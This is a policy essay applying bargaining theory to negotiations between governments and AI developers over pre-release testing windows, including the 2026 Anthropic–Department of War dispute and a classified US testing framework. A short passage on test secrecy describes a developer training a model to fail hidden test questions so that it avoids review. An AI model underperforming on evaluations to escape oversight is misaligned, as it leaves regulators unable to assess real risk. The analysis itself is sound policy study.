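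In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiations as two-level games, in which negotiators bargain with each other and also need approval at home from a legislature, a ruling party or the public. He called the deals that could win this approval a negotiator's "win-set". A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can refuse a concession by truthfully saying that the legislature would reject it. But if the win-sets are too small to overlap, the talks fail.

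His idea also applies to a government negotiating with companies. In the original invented example, suppose a group in the White House could block any window longer than 30 days. The two sides could no longer agree on the Nash solution of 32 days and would settle on 30. If another group could instead block any window shorter than 35 days, they would settle on 35. Officials who want a long window therefore benefit from hardliners on their own side, while opponents of regulation inside the government help developers get a shorter one.

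According to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), two senior officials described three camps in the West Wing. One camp wanted lighter regulation to help American companies compete with China, and Sacks's objections were close to its position. Trump also had voters to consider, and much of his own movement favoured regulating AI, Fortune (2026) reported in its account of the cancelled signing.

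Putnam used the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a negotiator makes a promise in good faith and then can't get it approved. The White House staff who prepared the May ceremony were in that position. After that, a developer had less reason to make concessions to them, because the president might reject the deal or offer better terms to someone who could call him directly.

In Putnam's standard case, the people who approve a deal at home are separate from the foreign negotiators. Technology companies took part at both levels. They helped shape the draft in talks with officials, and people who shared their objections then appealed to the president. A company with such access gives up little by agreeing with officials, because it has another chance to change the result.

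### Whether ruling out licensing weakened the threat

If developers took the order's clause against mandatory licensing to mean that a law was less likely, the threat model predicts a shorter window. In the invented example, reducing the chance of the law from 20% to 5% would move the Nash solution from 37 days to 33.25 days.

But the clause also reassures developers who fear that a voluntary scheme will become compulsory. Suppose that, without the clause, this fear made any agreement worth 10 points less to the developer. With a 20% chance of the law, the Nash solution would be 34.5 days. If the clause removed the fear and cut the chance of the law to 5%, the government would lose only a little over a day. It might gain more than it lost if the reassurance persuaded another company to join.

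The government gave up little legally with the clause against licensing. The clause limits only what its own section authorises, and the order elsewhere leaves agencies' existing powers intact. Congress can still pass a licensing law, and a later president can replace the order. Officials told Sacks that the order wouldn't bind a future administration, and that includes its promise against licensing.

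That same month, the government applied pressure in other ways, restricting foreign access to Anthropic's models and getting OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. CyberScoop reported that Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the absence of licensing but warned that the order should not become a way to punish companies for political reasons. Senator Mark Warner feared that officials would use the testing partnerships to press companies into changing their products or terms of service.

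Threats to use discretionary powers may be stronger than the threat of a law, but they are harder to bargain over. A developer can read a bill and estimate its cost and its chance of passing, but it has to guess how officials might use discretionary powers. Agreeing to a testing window may not protect it from the next demand.

### Europe's code, with a law behind it

The European Union passed its AI Act first and negotiated a voluntary code of practice afterwards. The Commission published the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that don't sign the code must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

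The law is now certain, so its probability in the threat model is 1. A developer can't avoid the law by agreeing to the code, so it compares the burden of following the code with that of complying with the law on its own. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. Google signed despite complaining that the code might slow European AI and expose trade secrets.

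xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and said other parts would harm innovation. Meta didn't sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta may also have feared that signing would make it harder to dispute the Commission's reading of the law later.

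Meta gained less by refusing in Europe than it would by refusing under the voluntary American order, because the Act still applies to the company. It allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Dividing the code into chapters probably helped the Commission with xAI, which might have rejected a single text because of its copyright terms. The safety chapter, which mattered most for testing, asks signatories to have independent evaluators examine their riskiest models, with some exceptions. It doesn't give a government institute a fixed number of days with an unreleased model, so even with a law behind the code, the EU did not obtain the term Washington was bargaining over.

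### When a weak law makes things worse

A threatened law gives a government leverage over a developer only if the law would leave the developer worse off. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a kind of law that would leave the developer better off and make its products less safe.

In their model, a creator builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Each can add safety, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount it adds. A safer product earns more revenue, which the two companies share. If they split it equally, and with the paper's simplest parameters, their payoffs are

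creator: 0.5s − g²

specialist: 0.5s − (s − g)²

where g is the safety that the creator builds in and s is the safety of the final product. Without a law, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50.

Suppose a law requires specialists to reach a safety level of 0.49, when the product is already safer than that. The creator can then leave all the safety work to the specialist. The specialist still makes a tiny profit, so it complies, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

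| Safety standard | Creator adds | Final safety | Creator's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49, for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the creator and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Safety can fall further. With these payoffs, a standard just above 0.375 would reduce it by almost a quarter. A lower standard would have no effect, because the creator would earn more by adding its usual 0.25. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard that applies only to specialists will backfire unless one of the two companies takes all the revenue.

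Standards that apply to both companies can double the product's safety and leave both better off. Without a law, neither can trust the other to make the extra investment in safety. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

The model treats safety as a single number and assumes that companies always obey the standard and that revenue rises with safety. Revenue may not rise with safety, because customers often can't tell how safe an AI product is, and much of the harm from a cyber attack or a pathogen would fall on people who never bought it. The basic version also leaves out performance, but Laufer and colleagues add it in a second version and find that weak standards can still backfire.

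A government negotiating with a frontier developer should therefore threaten rules that apply to the developer itself. If it threatens to regulate only the hospitals and banks that use AI, the developer may prefer that law to any deal on offer.

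## Fixed red lines

So far, each side in the invented negotiation has accepted any access window better for it than no deal. A side with a red line rejects some windows that would leave it better off. Suppose the developer announces that it will never allow more than 40 days, and the government believes it. The two sides can no longer agree on a 42-day window, even though it would be slightly better for the developer than no deal. The zone of agreement shrinks from 20–44 days to 20–40.

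| Developer's red line (days) | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 32 |
| 40 | 32 | 30.9 |
| 32 | 32 | 28 |
| 30 | 30 | 27.1 |
| 22 | 22 | 21.8 |
| 18 | No deal | No deal |

(All figures invented.)

The Nash solution is a 32-day window, where the product of the two sides' gains is highest. A 40-day limit still allows 32 days, so it doesn't change the solution. A 30-day limit moves the solution to 30 days, because the product rises all the way up to that point. With an 18-day limit, the government would lose 2 points by agreeing, so it walks away, and the developer misses out on the 24 points it would have gained from a 32-day window.

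The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves even with the 40-day limit, because it gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. The developer's maximum is still 48 points, but the government's falls from 24 to 20:

(88 − 2w) / 48 = (w − 20) / 20

which gives w ≈ 30.9.

Nash's solution stays at 32 days because of contraction independence, an axiom better known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The two sides didn't choose a window above 40 days when they could have, so losing those options gives them no reason to change their choice.

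Critics reply that the lost options were relevant because they were the government's best possible outcomes, and what a party could hope to get affects what it can reasonably insist on. With a limit of exactly 32 days, for example, Nash's rule gives the government everything it could still get and the developer only half of its maximum. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives 28 days, at which each side gets two-thirds of its maximum.

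But their rule is awkward too, because it rewards a developer for ruling out 41 days even if nobody would ever have agreed to 41. Under Nash's rule, a red line helps the developer only if it is below 32 days.

### How binding yourself can win concessions

Under Nash's rule, a 30-day limit raises the developer's gain from 24 points to 28 and cuts the government's from 12 to 10. A 22-day limit would give the developer 44 points and leave the government with 2. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this advantage in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He argued that a negotiator who can't concede may force the other side to do so, contrary to the common assumption that more freedom makes a negotiator stronger.

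In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

The same arithmetic applies to the access window. A 30-day deal is worth 28 points to the developer, so a 30-day limit holds only if the developer's penalty for exceeding it is at least 28 points. With a penalty of only 10 points, the developer would still accept up to 39 days rather than lose the deal, and a well-informed government could insist on 39. A red line that would win more for the side that draws it needs a larger penalty, which makes it harder to make believable. A 22-day limit, for example, would need a penalty of 44 points.

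Companies and governments rarely make bets like this, but other things can make it hard for them to back down. A law that the negotiator can't change is the firmest constraint. It is hard to argue with an official who says secrecy law prevents him from showing test questions to engineers without security clearance. A policy that his own minister wrote last month is weaker, because the minister can withdraw it.

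Public promises also work if outsiders can tell when someone breaks them. Journalists can count the days in an access window, but they would find it much harder to catch a company retreating from a promise to allow only "reasonable" testing.

In AI companies, staff may matter more than either, because good researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs. Google chose not to renew a Pentagon contract in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. If a chief executive can truthfully say that her best engineers would resign if she conceded, she has a credible reason to refuse, much like the house buyer who would lose his bet.

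Reputation gives a company that expects to negotiate with many governments more reason to hold a red line, since each government will ask for whatever the last one got. This reason is less convincing when the company is known to have changed its mind. Anthropic, for instance, had already dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

### When both sides bind themselves

Schelling's tactic is dangerous if both sides use it. If the developer binds itself to accept at most 25 days and the government binds itself to require at least 35, no number of days will satisfy both.

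| | Government stays flexible | Government insists on at least 35 days |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer stays flexible** | 32 days (24, 12) | 35 days (18, 15) |
| **Developer insists on at most 25 days** | 25 days (38, 5) | No deal (0, 0) |

(The developer's points come first. All figures invented.)

Each side does best by committing to a fixed red line while the other stays flexible. If both commit, they reach no agreement, even though both know there is a 24-day range of terms that each would accept.

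In the equilibrium of this game in which both sides choose at random, the developer binds itself 37.5% of the time and the government about 44%. Because neither side can be sure what the other will do, the talks fail about one time in six. On average the developer gets 21.4 points and the government 9.4, so both would be better off if neither could bind itself.

The economist Vincent Crawford developed this idea in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). In his model, a side that has committed itself can still back down at a loss, but it learns the size of the loss only after committing. In the example, the developer would give in to a 35-day demand if it would lose less than 18 points by backing down. The government would accept 25 days only if it would lose less than 5. If both losses turn out to be higher than these limits, the deal fails. Crawford argues that rational negotiators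 can therefore reach an impasse even when neither is mistaken about what a deal is worth to either side.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War each publicly drew a red line in a dispute over military use of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The dispute did not involve pre-release testing, and the company's testing agreement with CAISI continued during it.

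Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on both sides' emails and sworn statements. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

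Dario Amodei gave the Department a different reason for each red line. He said that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not been written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, set the Department's own red line. On 9 January he ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he told Amodei in person that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that no supplier would have a veto over the Department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide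 Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth wrote that the Department's position "has never wavered and will never waver", and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic declared that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position, so retreating would now be embarrassing for either side.

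Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks, set out the Department's reasons in a memo of 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that the company wanted terms stricter than the law, had used the talks for publicity, and had asked for an "approval role" in operational decisions.

Michael later explained that last charge by saying that Anthropic's leaders had told the Department at a December meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms. If Michael's account of the meeting is right, Anthropic may have meant to show flexibility, but the Department understood this as a demand for a veto.

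The two sides were still exchanging drafts in private. Hegseth formally designated the company on 3 March, and the next morning Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here." The formal letter was narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the Department.

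Hegseth had relied on two laws, so the case went to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond first. The law at issue in her court covers sabotage by an "adversary", and she saw no basis for treating Anthropic as one. She added that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

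The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the other law. On 8 April it refused to suspend that designation, weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the military's needs during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers risks from "any person". The majority concluded that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

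Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms. But in Lin's earlier account of what appear to be the same incidents, the refusals came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic fixed them, and Amodei told the Department he had no objection to the operation. The dissenting appeals judge would have required malicious intent under this law too.

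On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

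Neither side had changed its position by then. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's products were "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The California injunction still blocked one designation while the other remained in force.

Anthropic had told the court in California that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. A reservation point normally moves when the no-deal alternative gets so much worse. Anthropic's position didn't change, which suggests a real red line. But the company may also have expected to win in court, or thought giving in would hurt it more among its staff and customers.

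The appeals ruling could make red lines riskier for other developers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government may now be able to use a law associated with hostile suppliers against domestic companies whose restrictions hinder it. A developer that sells to the military might reasonably worry that the government would use the law against it for refusing a testing term.

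### Ways around a red line

If the developer won't go above 25 days and the government won't go below 35, no number will satisfy both. Negotiators can sometimes still reach a deal by changing another term of the agreement.

A developer and a government can separate the issues, sign what they agree on and leave out the rest. Anthropic and the US government in effect did this in April 2026, when Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos while the company and the government were fighting in court over Claude.

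Separating out the disputed term fails if it is the main thing one side wants, or if a side needs the same term from everyone. Hegseth had demanded "any lawful use" in all AI contracts, so an exception for Anthropic would have given every other supplier an argument for one. A party that sets an issue aside also can no longer trade it for something else.

Another approach is to redefine the term. Suppose the developer's 25-day limit applies to the time before any launch, while the government wants 35 days of testing before the public gets the model. The developer could launch to a small group of customers after 25 days and wait another ten before releasing the model generally. Both sides could then say they had kept their word. Schelling recommended helping an opponent find such a reinterpretation, because people concede more easily if they have an excuse. Diplomats dealing with Iran's nuclear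 red line have long looked for similar ways to reinterpret the word "enrichment".

But the new wording has to solve the problem. If the government wanted 35 days because a dangerous model could do harm even with only a few customers, the staged launch doesn't help. Vague wording can also postpone a dispute to a worse moment. A contract that bans "fully autonomous" weapons without specifying how much human supervision is enough might satisfy both sides until a commander wants to use a weapon that operates with little supervision.

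One side can keep its red line and still reach a deal by compensating the other. In the invented example, the government loses 2 points by agreeing to the developer's 18-day limit. Suppose the developer also gives the government a version of the model with reduced safeguards, which adds 6 points for the government and takes 10 from the developer. The government then gains 4 points overall, and the developer still gains 42.

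Paying a party to cross its own red line is much harder. Some parties will drop a declared red line for enough money, but if the objection is moral, an offer can make things worse. *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues, 2007) describes how Israeli settlers and Palestinians responded to hypothetical peace deals. Among people who considered the disputed issues sacred, adding money to a deal increased anger and support for violence. Amodei had said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the Department's terms, so a larger contract would have looked like a bribe.

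A time limit suits a red line that depends on facts that may change. Amodei said some uses were beyond what "today's technology" could safely do, so his objection to autonomous weapons might lapse as models improve. The two sides could have kept that restriction for a year and then reviewed the evidence. His objection to surveillance would depend more on whether Congress changed the law. In the access-window example, a developer might accept 35 days for its next model if the limit then returned to 25.

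Temporary terms tend to become permanent. OpenAI accepted government approval of GPT-5.6's first customers as a short-term step, but had no guarantee that officials wouldn't ask again. A side that expects to be weaker when the terms come up for review will want a concession now in return for accepting that risk.

Finally, a neutral tester can help if the red line comes from distrust. A developer that refuses to give an intelligence agency a model without safeguards might give it to an evaluator both sides trust, which would tell the agency only whether the model had passed. Testing might also have eased the Department's fear that Anthropic could hide something in Claude. Lin noted in the order that the Department and its cloud providers already tested each new Claude model before approving it, and that the government didn't explain in its record why this was not enough.

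Some tests require secrets that no outsider may see, so a neutral tester is of little use for them. A neutral tester also cannot settle a dispute over who gets to decide. A trusted laboratory could have measured how often Claude misidentified a target, but Hegseth would still have refused to let a supplier set the acceptable error rate.

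## Uncertain red lines

Anthropic and the Department of War had announced their red lines, so each knew what the other would refuse. Most negotiators have to guess the other side's limits. A government asking for an access window rarely knows the longest one the developer would accept, and the developer may not know the shortest one that would still be useful to the government.

The two sides also don't know exactly how capable a model has to be before its release is dangerous. A developer could reveal its own negotiating limit if it wanted to, but finding this danger threshold requires research.

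### A demand the developer may refuse

Suppose the government can propose one testing window, and the developer can only accept or refuse. As in the original invented example, the government needs at least 20 days and gains a point for each day above that. It thinks the developer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 24 and 64 days. Even the least patient developer in that range would accept 24 days, so there is always a deal that suits both sides.

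If the government demands d days, the chance that the developer accepts is (64 − d)/40. The government's expected gain is therefore

(d − 20) × (64 − d)/40

| Demand (days) | Chance of refusal | Gain if the developer accepts | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0% | 4 | 4.0 |
| 32 | 20% | 12 | 9.6 |
| 42 | 45% | 22 | 12.1 |
| 52 | 70% | 32 | 9.6 |
| 60 | 90% | 40 | 4.0 |

(All figures invented.)

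The government's best demand is 42 days, halfway between 20 and 64. The developer refuses it 45% of the time, although a deal was always possible. The government is still not making a mistake, because asking for 24 days would remove the risk of refusal but earn it only a third as much on average.

Now suppose the government has better information and knows the developer's limit is between 39 and 49 days. The average limit is still 44, but the best demand is now 39, which the developer never refuses. Asking for 40 would gain the government one more point if the developer accepted, but there would be a 10% chance of losing the 19 points it could get by asking for 39.

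The general rule follows from the same formula. If the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between a and b, and the government's minimum is g, its expected gain from a demand between a and b is

(d − g) × (b − d)/(b − a)

This is highest at d = (b + g)/2. If a is already at or above that point, asking for more than a only lowers the expected gain, so the government asks for a and runs no risk of refusal. The condition is

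a ≥ (b + g)/2

or, rearranged, a − g ≥ b − a. In other words, the government plays safe when the gain it can be sure of is at least as large as the range of its uncertainty. With limits between 24 and 64, the sure gain is 4 and the range is 40. With limits between 39 and 49, the sure gain is 19 and the range is only 10.

Under this rule, a government that gets less out of testing takes bigger risks because it has less to lose. If the government needed 38 days instead of 20, and the developer's limit was between 39 and 49, the government would demand 43.5 days and the developer would again refuse 45% of the time.

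In practice, officials can make a smaller demand after a refusal. But a developer that expects this may refuse a demand for 42 days even if it could accept 50. Another round of negotiation may also leave less time for testing.

### Why the developer doesn't reveal its limit

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon similarly asked why states fight when war harms both sides and there should always be a settlement that both prefer. Part of his answer is that a state that doesn't know how much its opponent would give up to avoid war may demand more than the opponent is sure to accept, and so risk a war. The government that demands 42 days also accepts some risk of no agreement for a chance at better terms.

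Fearon pointed out that private information can't explain the failure by itself, because the two sides could tell each other the truth. They don't, because each benefits from seeming more willing to fight than it is. A developer with a limit of 44 days has the same incentive to mislead. If it admitted its limit, the government would demand 44 days and the developer would gain nothing, so it would rather claim a limit of 25. A developer with a limit of 60 would also claim 25, so the government learns nothing from the claim.

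The developer can gain more on average when the government knows less about the developer's limit. Suppose the developer gains 2 points for each day that the agreed window falls short of that limit. If the government thinks the limit is between 24 and 64 days, the developer gains 12.1 points on average, counting failed talks as zero. If the government knows the limit is between 39 and 49 days, the average gain is only 10 points.

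A developer's claim about its red line is more convincing if a developer willing to accept more couldn't easily make the same claim. For example, a large customer's contract with a delivery date and a penalty for lateness is better evidence than a letter complaining about delay, especially if the developer signed the contract before the talks began.

Fearon also thought that states may fight because neither can trust the other to keep a settlement. Similarly, a developer may refuse a reasonable testing window because it expects officials to ask for more next year, even if they guessed its limit correctly. An observer may then wrongly conclude that the officials misjudged the limit.

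### What no procedure can guarantee

The take-it-or-leave-it format partly caused the failures in the example, since both sides would always accept a window fixed by rule at 24 days. But if the government's minimum and the developer's maximum could each be anywhere between 20 and 60 days, no fixed window would always be acceptable to both. When the minimum exceeds the maximum, no window would be.

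The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general result about such cases in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). They considered a seller with one item and one possible buyer, under these conditions:

- Each knows what the item is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other.
- The two values are independent of each other, and each can fall anywhere within a continuous range.
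- The ranges overlap, so trade would sometimes benefit both sides and sometimes not.
- Both care only about their average gain and are indifferent to risk.

Under these conditions, no procedure can ensure that trade happens whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, unless somebody expects to lose by taking part or an outsider puts in money. The theorem applies even to long talks and neutral mediators, as long as each side acts in its own interest.

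In the access-window example, the government corresponds to the seller, the developer to the buyer and the number of days to the price. The comparison holds if each extra day is worth the same to each side as the one before.

A sealed-bid game shows how much this can cost. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson let a buyer and a seller each write down a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise they don't trade. Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's value c are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In the best-known equilibrium,

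buyer's offer = (2/3)v + 1/12

seller's price = (2/3)c + 1/4

Whenever trade is possible, the buyer offers less than the item is worth to them or the seller asks for more, and often both do. They trade only if the offer is at least as high as the seller's price, which simplifies to

v − c ≥ 1/4

A quarter of the range from 20 to 60 days is 10 days. A government that needs 20 days would ask for 30, and a developer that can accept 44 would offer 39.3, so they would settle on 34.7. A government that needs 30 days would ask for 36.7, and a developer that can accept 38 would offer only 35.3. They would fail to agree, although anything from 30 to 38 days would have been acceptable to both.

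The two sides miss 7/16 of the deals that would have benefited both, or about 44%. The missed deals are the ones with the least to gain, though, so the loss in value is much smaller. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be 1/6, counting the cases where no trade is worthwhile as zero. The game's average gain is

1/6 − 5/192 = 27/192

which is 27/32 of the possible total, or about 84%. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better with these values. The game also has worse equilibria. If each side expects the other to name an impossible price, neither can do any better by being reasonable, and they never trade.

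Negotiators can still do better by changing the conditions. An auditor who could inspect a developer's launch plans would leave the government with less to guess, while a mediator who only heard each side's claims would not. Outside money can also help. If a legislature paid for the testers and their equipment, the government might find a shorter testing window worthwhile, and there might again be a window length that both sides would always accept.

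### When nobody knows where danger begins

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied uncertainty about the danger itself in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). They divided 400 students into groups of ten. Each student had ten chips that cost €0.10 each to contribute and ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15, which represented a climate catastrophe. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and made non-binding pledges.

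When students know the threshold, selfish ones have a good reason to cooperate. If everyone gives 15 chips, each pays €6 and gets €7.50 back. A student who expects the others to give their share could save €6 by giving nothing, but the group would then miss the threshold and she would lose €15.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Once a group has given 100, each further chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each member. With the €0.05 payment included, an expensive chip costs the student who gives it €1 and is worth €0.20 to her and €2 to the whole group. The group should give all 200 chips, yet each student would rather leave the expensive ones to the others.

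The students behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. Groups that knew the threshold was 150 mostly avoided the loss, even when Barrett and Dannenberg made its size uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. When the threshold was uncertain, groups typically gave too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and students contributed less than they had pledged.

In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the uncertainty about the threshold and found that behaviour changed sharply at a certain level. The payoffs of the first experiment explain why. If the threshold lies somewhere within a range of R chips, giving one more chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to the giver, which covers the €1 cost only if R is about 16 or less. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 50 would therefore make no difference to a selfish student,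 but narrowing it from 20 to 10 would.

AI developers could face a similar problem. If they all knew that a certain level of hacking ability would lead to a disaster that hurt the whole industry, each would have a strong reason to stop short of it if the others did too. If the level is uncertain, each can tell itself that one more improvement will probably be fine. The experiments also suggest that better evidence about where the danger begins would help cooperation more than better estimates of how bad a disaster would be. Pre-deployment testing can supply some of that evidence, but a few more tests may not change anyone's behaviour if the danger could still begin anywhere within a wide range.

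The comparison has limits. In the experiments, only the total mattered, so a generous student could make up for a stingy one, whereas a single AI developer that releases a dangerous model can cause the harm however careful the others have been. Developers also earn money from greater capability, so they are more tempted to go further than the students were to save a few euros. However, the few frontier developers deal with one another for years, which gives them more chances to punish a rival that breaks its commitments.

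AI may not have a single threshold either. A model that can break into hospital computers this year may be fairly harmless after the hospitals fix the flaws. A government can draw a precise line of its own, as lawmakers have done with compute thresholds, but the line changes a developer's incentives only if crossing it has serious consequences.

### The unpublished US framework

American developers faced both uncertainties after the White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August 2026. The benchmark tests are classified, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold at which the framework covers a model is classified too. The White House order describes the benchmarking process as classified but doesn't expressly describe the threshold that way, so officials may have had some freedom to publish the threshold.

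*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House kept the framework private even though it is not classified. An official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

Some of the contents leaked almost at once. Officials went through the text with companies at the White House on 4 August, and sources briefed on the meetings described it in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said the text covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either quality. It excludes open models, whose parameters anyone can download. During the 30-day review, models would stay in high-security environments with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as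 close to release as possible.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) interprets the limit on employees to mean that a company's staff might not be able to use its model freely during the review. That could reduce the danger from internal use, which outside testers often miss. It would also make each day of testing more of a burden on developers, so they would accept only shorter windows.

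The administration may not even have settled which models the framework would cover. The day after the briefing, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner. Officials met several leading developers on 3 December, but the milestones in CNA's account all belong to the separate accord that companies signed in September. Most of what outsiders know about the framework's text therefore comes from unnamed sources who described it in August.

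### The case for secrecy and its costs

Officials have a good reason to hide the test questions. A developer that knew them could train a model to fail them, and so avoid a review without making the model any less dangerous. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, which American regulators revealed in 2015 had been programmed to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. The questions may also contain intelligence. A realistic hacking test could use software flaws that the NSA has found and not yet disclosed, or resemble a network that the agency defends.

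These reasons for secrecy are weaker for the threshold. A school can publish its syllabus and pass mark and still keep the exam questions secret. If a developer learns where the line is and builds a model that really is less capable, the government has what it wanted. But publishing a very precise threshold might show an enemy which attacks American networks can't withstand, so officials may only be able to describe it in general terms.

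Neither reason justifies hiding the rest of the framework, such as who counts as a trusted partner or which employees can use a model under review. A hostile government would learn little from these rules, and developers need to know them to decide whether to take part.

Some of the cost of secrecy falls on the government. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer would lose 40 points through trouble with officials if it launched a covered model without telling them. A review would cost it 10 points. Asking whether the model is covered costs c points, in staff time and in revealing its plans. If the chance that the model is covered is p, staying silent costs 40p on average and asking costs c + 10p. The developer should therefore ask only if

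p > c/30

A large company with security-cleared staff and regular contacts at the NSA might have a c of 2, so it would ask whenever the chance was above about 7%. A small company with a c of 12 would ask only if the chance was above 40%. If the chance was 30%, the small company would launch without asking, and the government would never examine a model it might badly want to see. If officials published even a rough threshold, the small company could work out much of the answer itself.

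The companies briefed on the framework already have an advantage. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published. Leaving open models out of the framework could help the companies that make them by reducing the obstacles they face. But Nolan found that some of these companies worry customers will prefer closed models with the government's apparent approval.

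The exclusion is also hard to defend on safety grounds. It leaves out the Chinese open models that Nolan describes as the ones Washington worries about most. An American company could avoid a review by publishing its model's parameters, after which nobody could recall the copies. The White House may have thought that a voluntary American review would never reach Chinese developers anyway, and that burdening their American open-model competitors would only help them.

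The phrase "state-of-the-art" causes a different problem, because it compares a model with its rivals and not with the harm it could do. If a stronger model came out next month, the developer of today's best model could argue that its model was no longer covered, even though that model could still break into the same computers.

Secrecy also makes it harder to judge whether the scheme is voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, also called it de facto licensing in a statement quoted by Nolan. Neither critic can prove this from an unpublished text, and a company in a dispute with officials has no published rules to cite as evidence that it complied.

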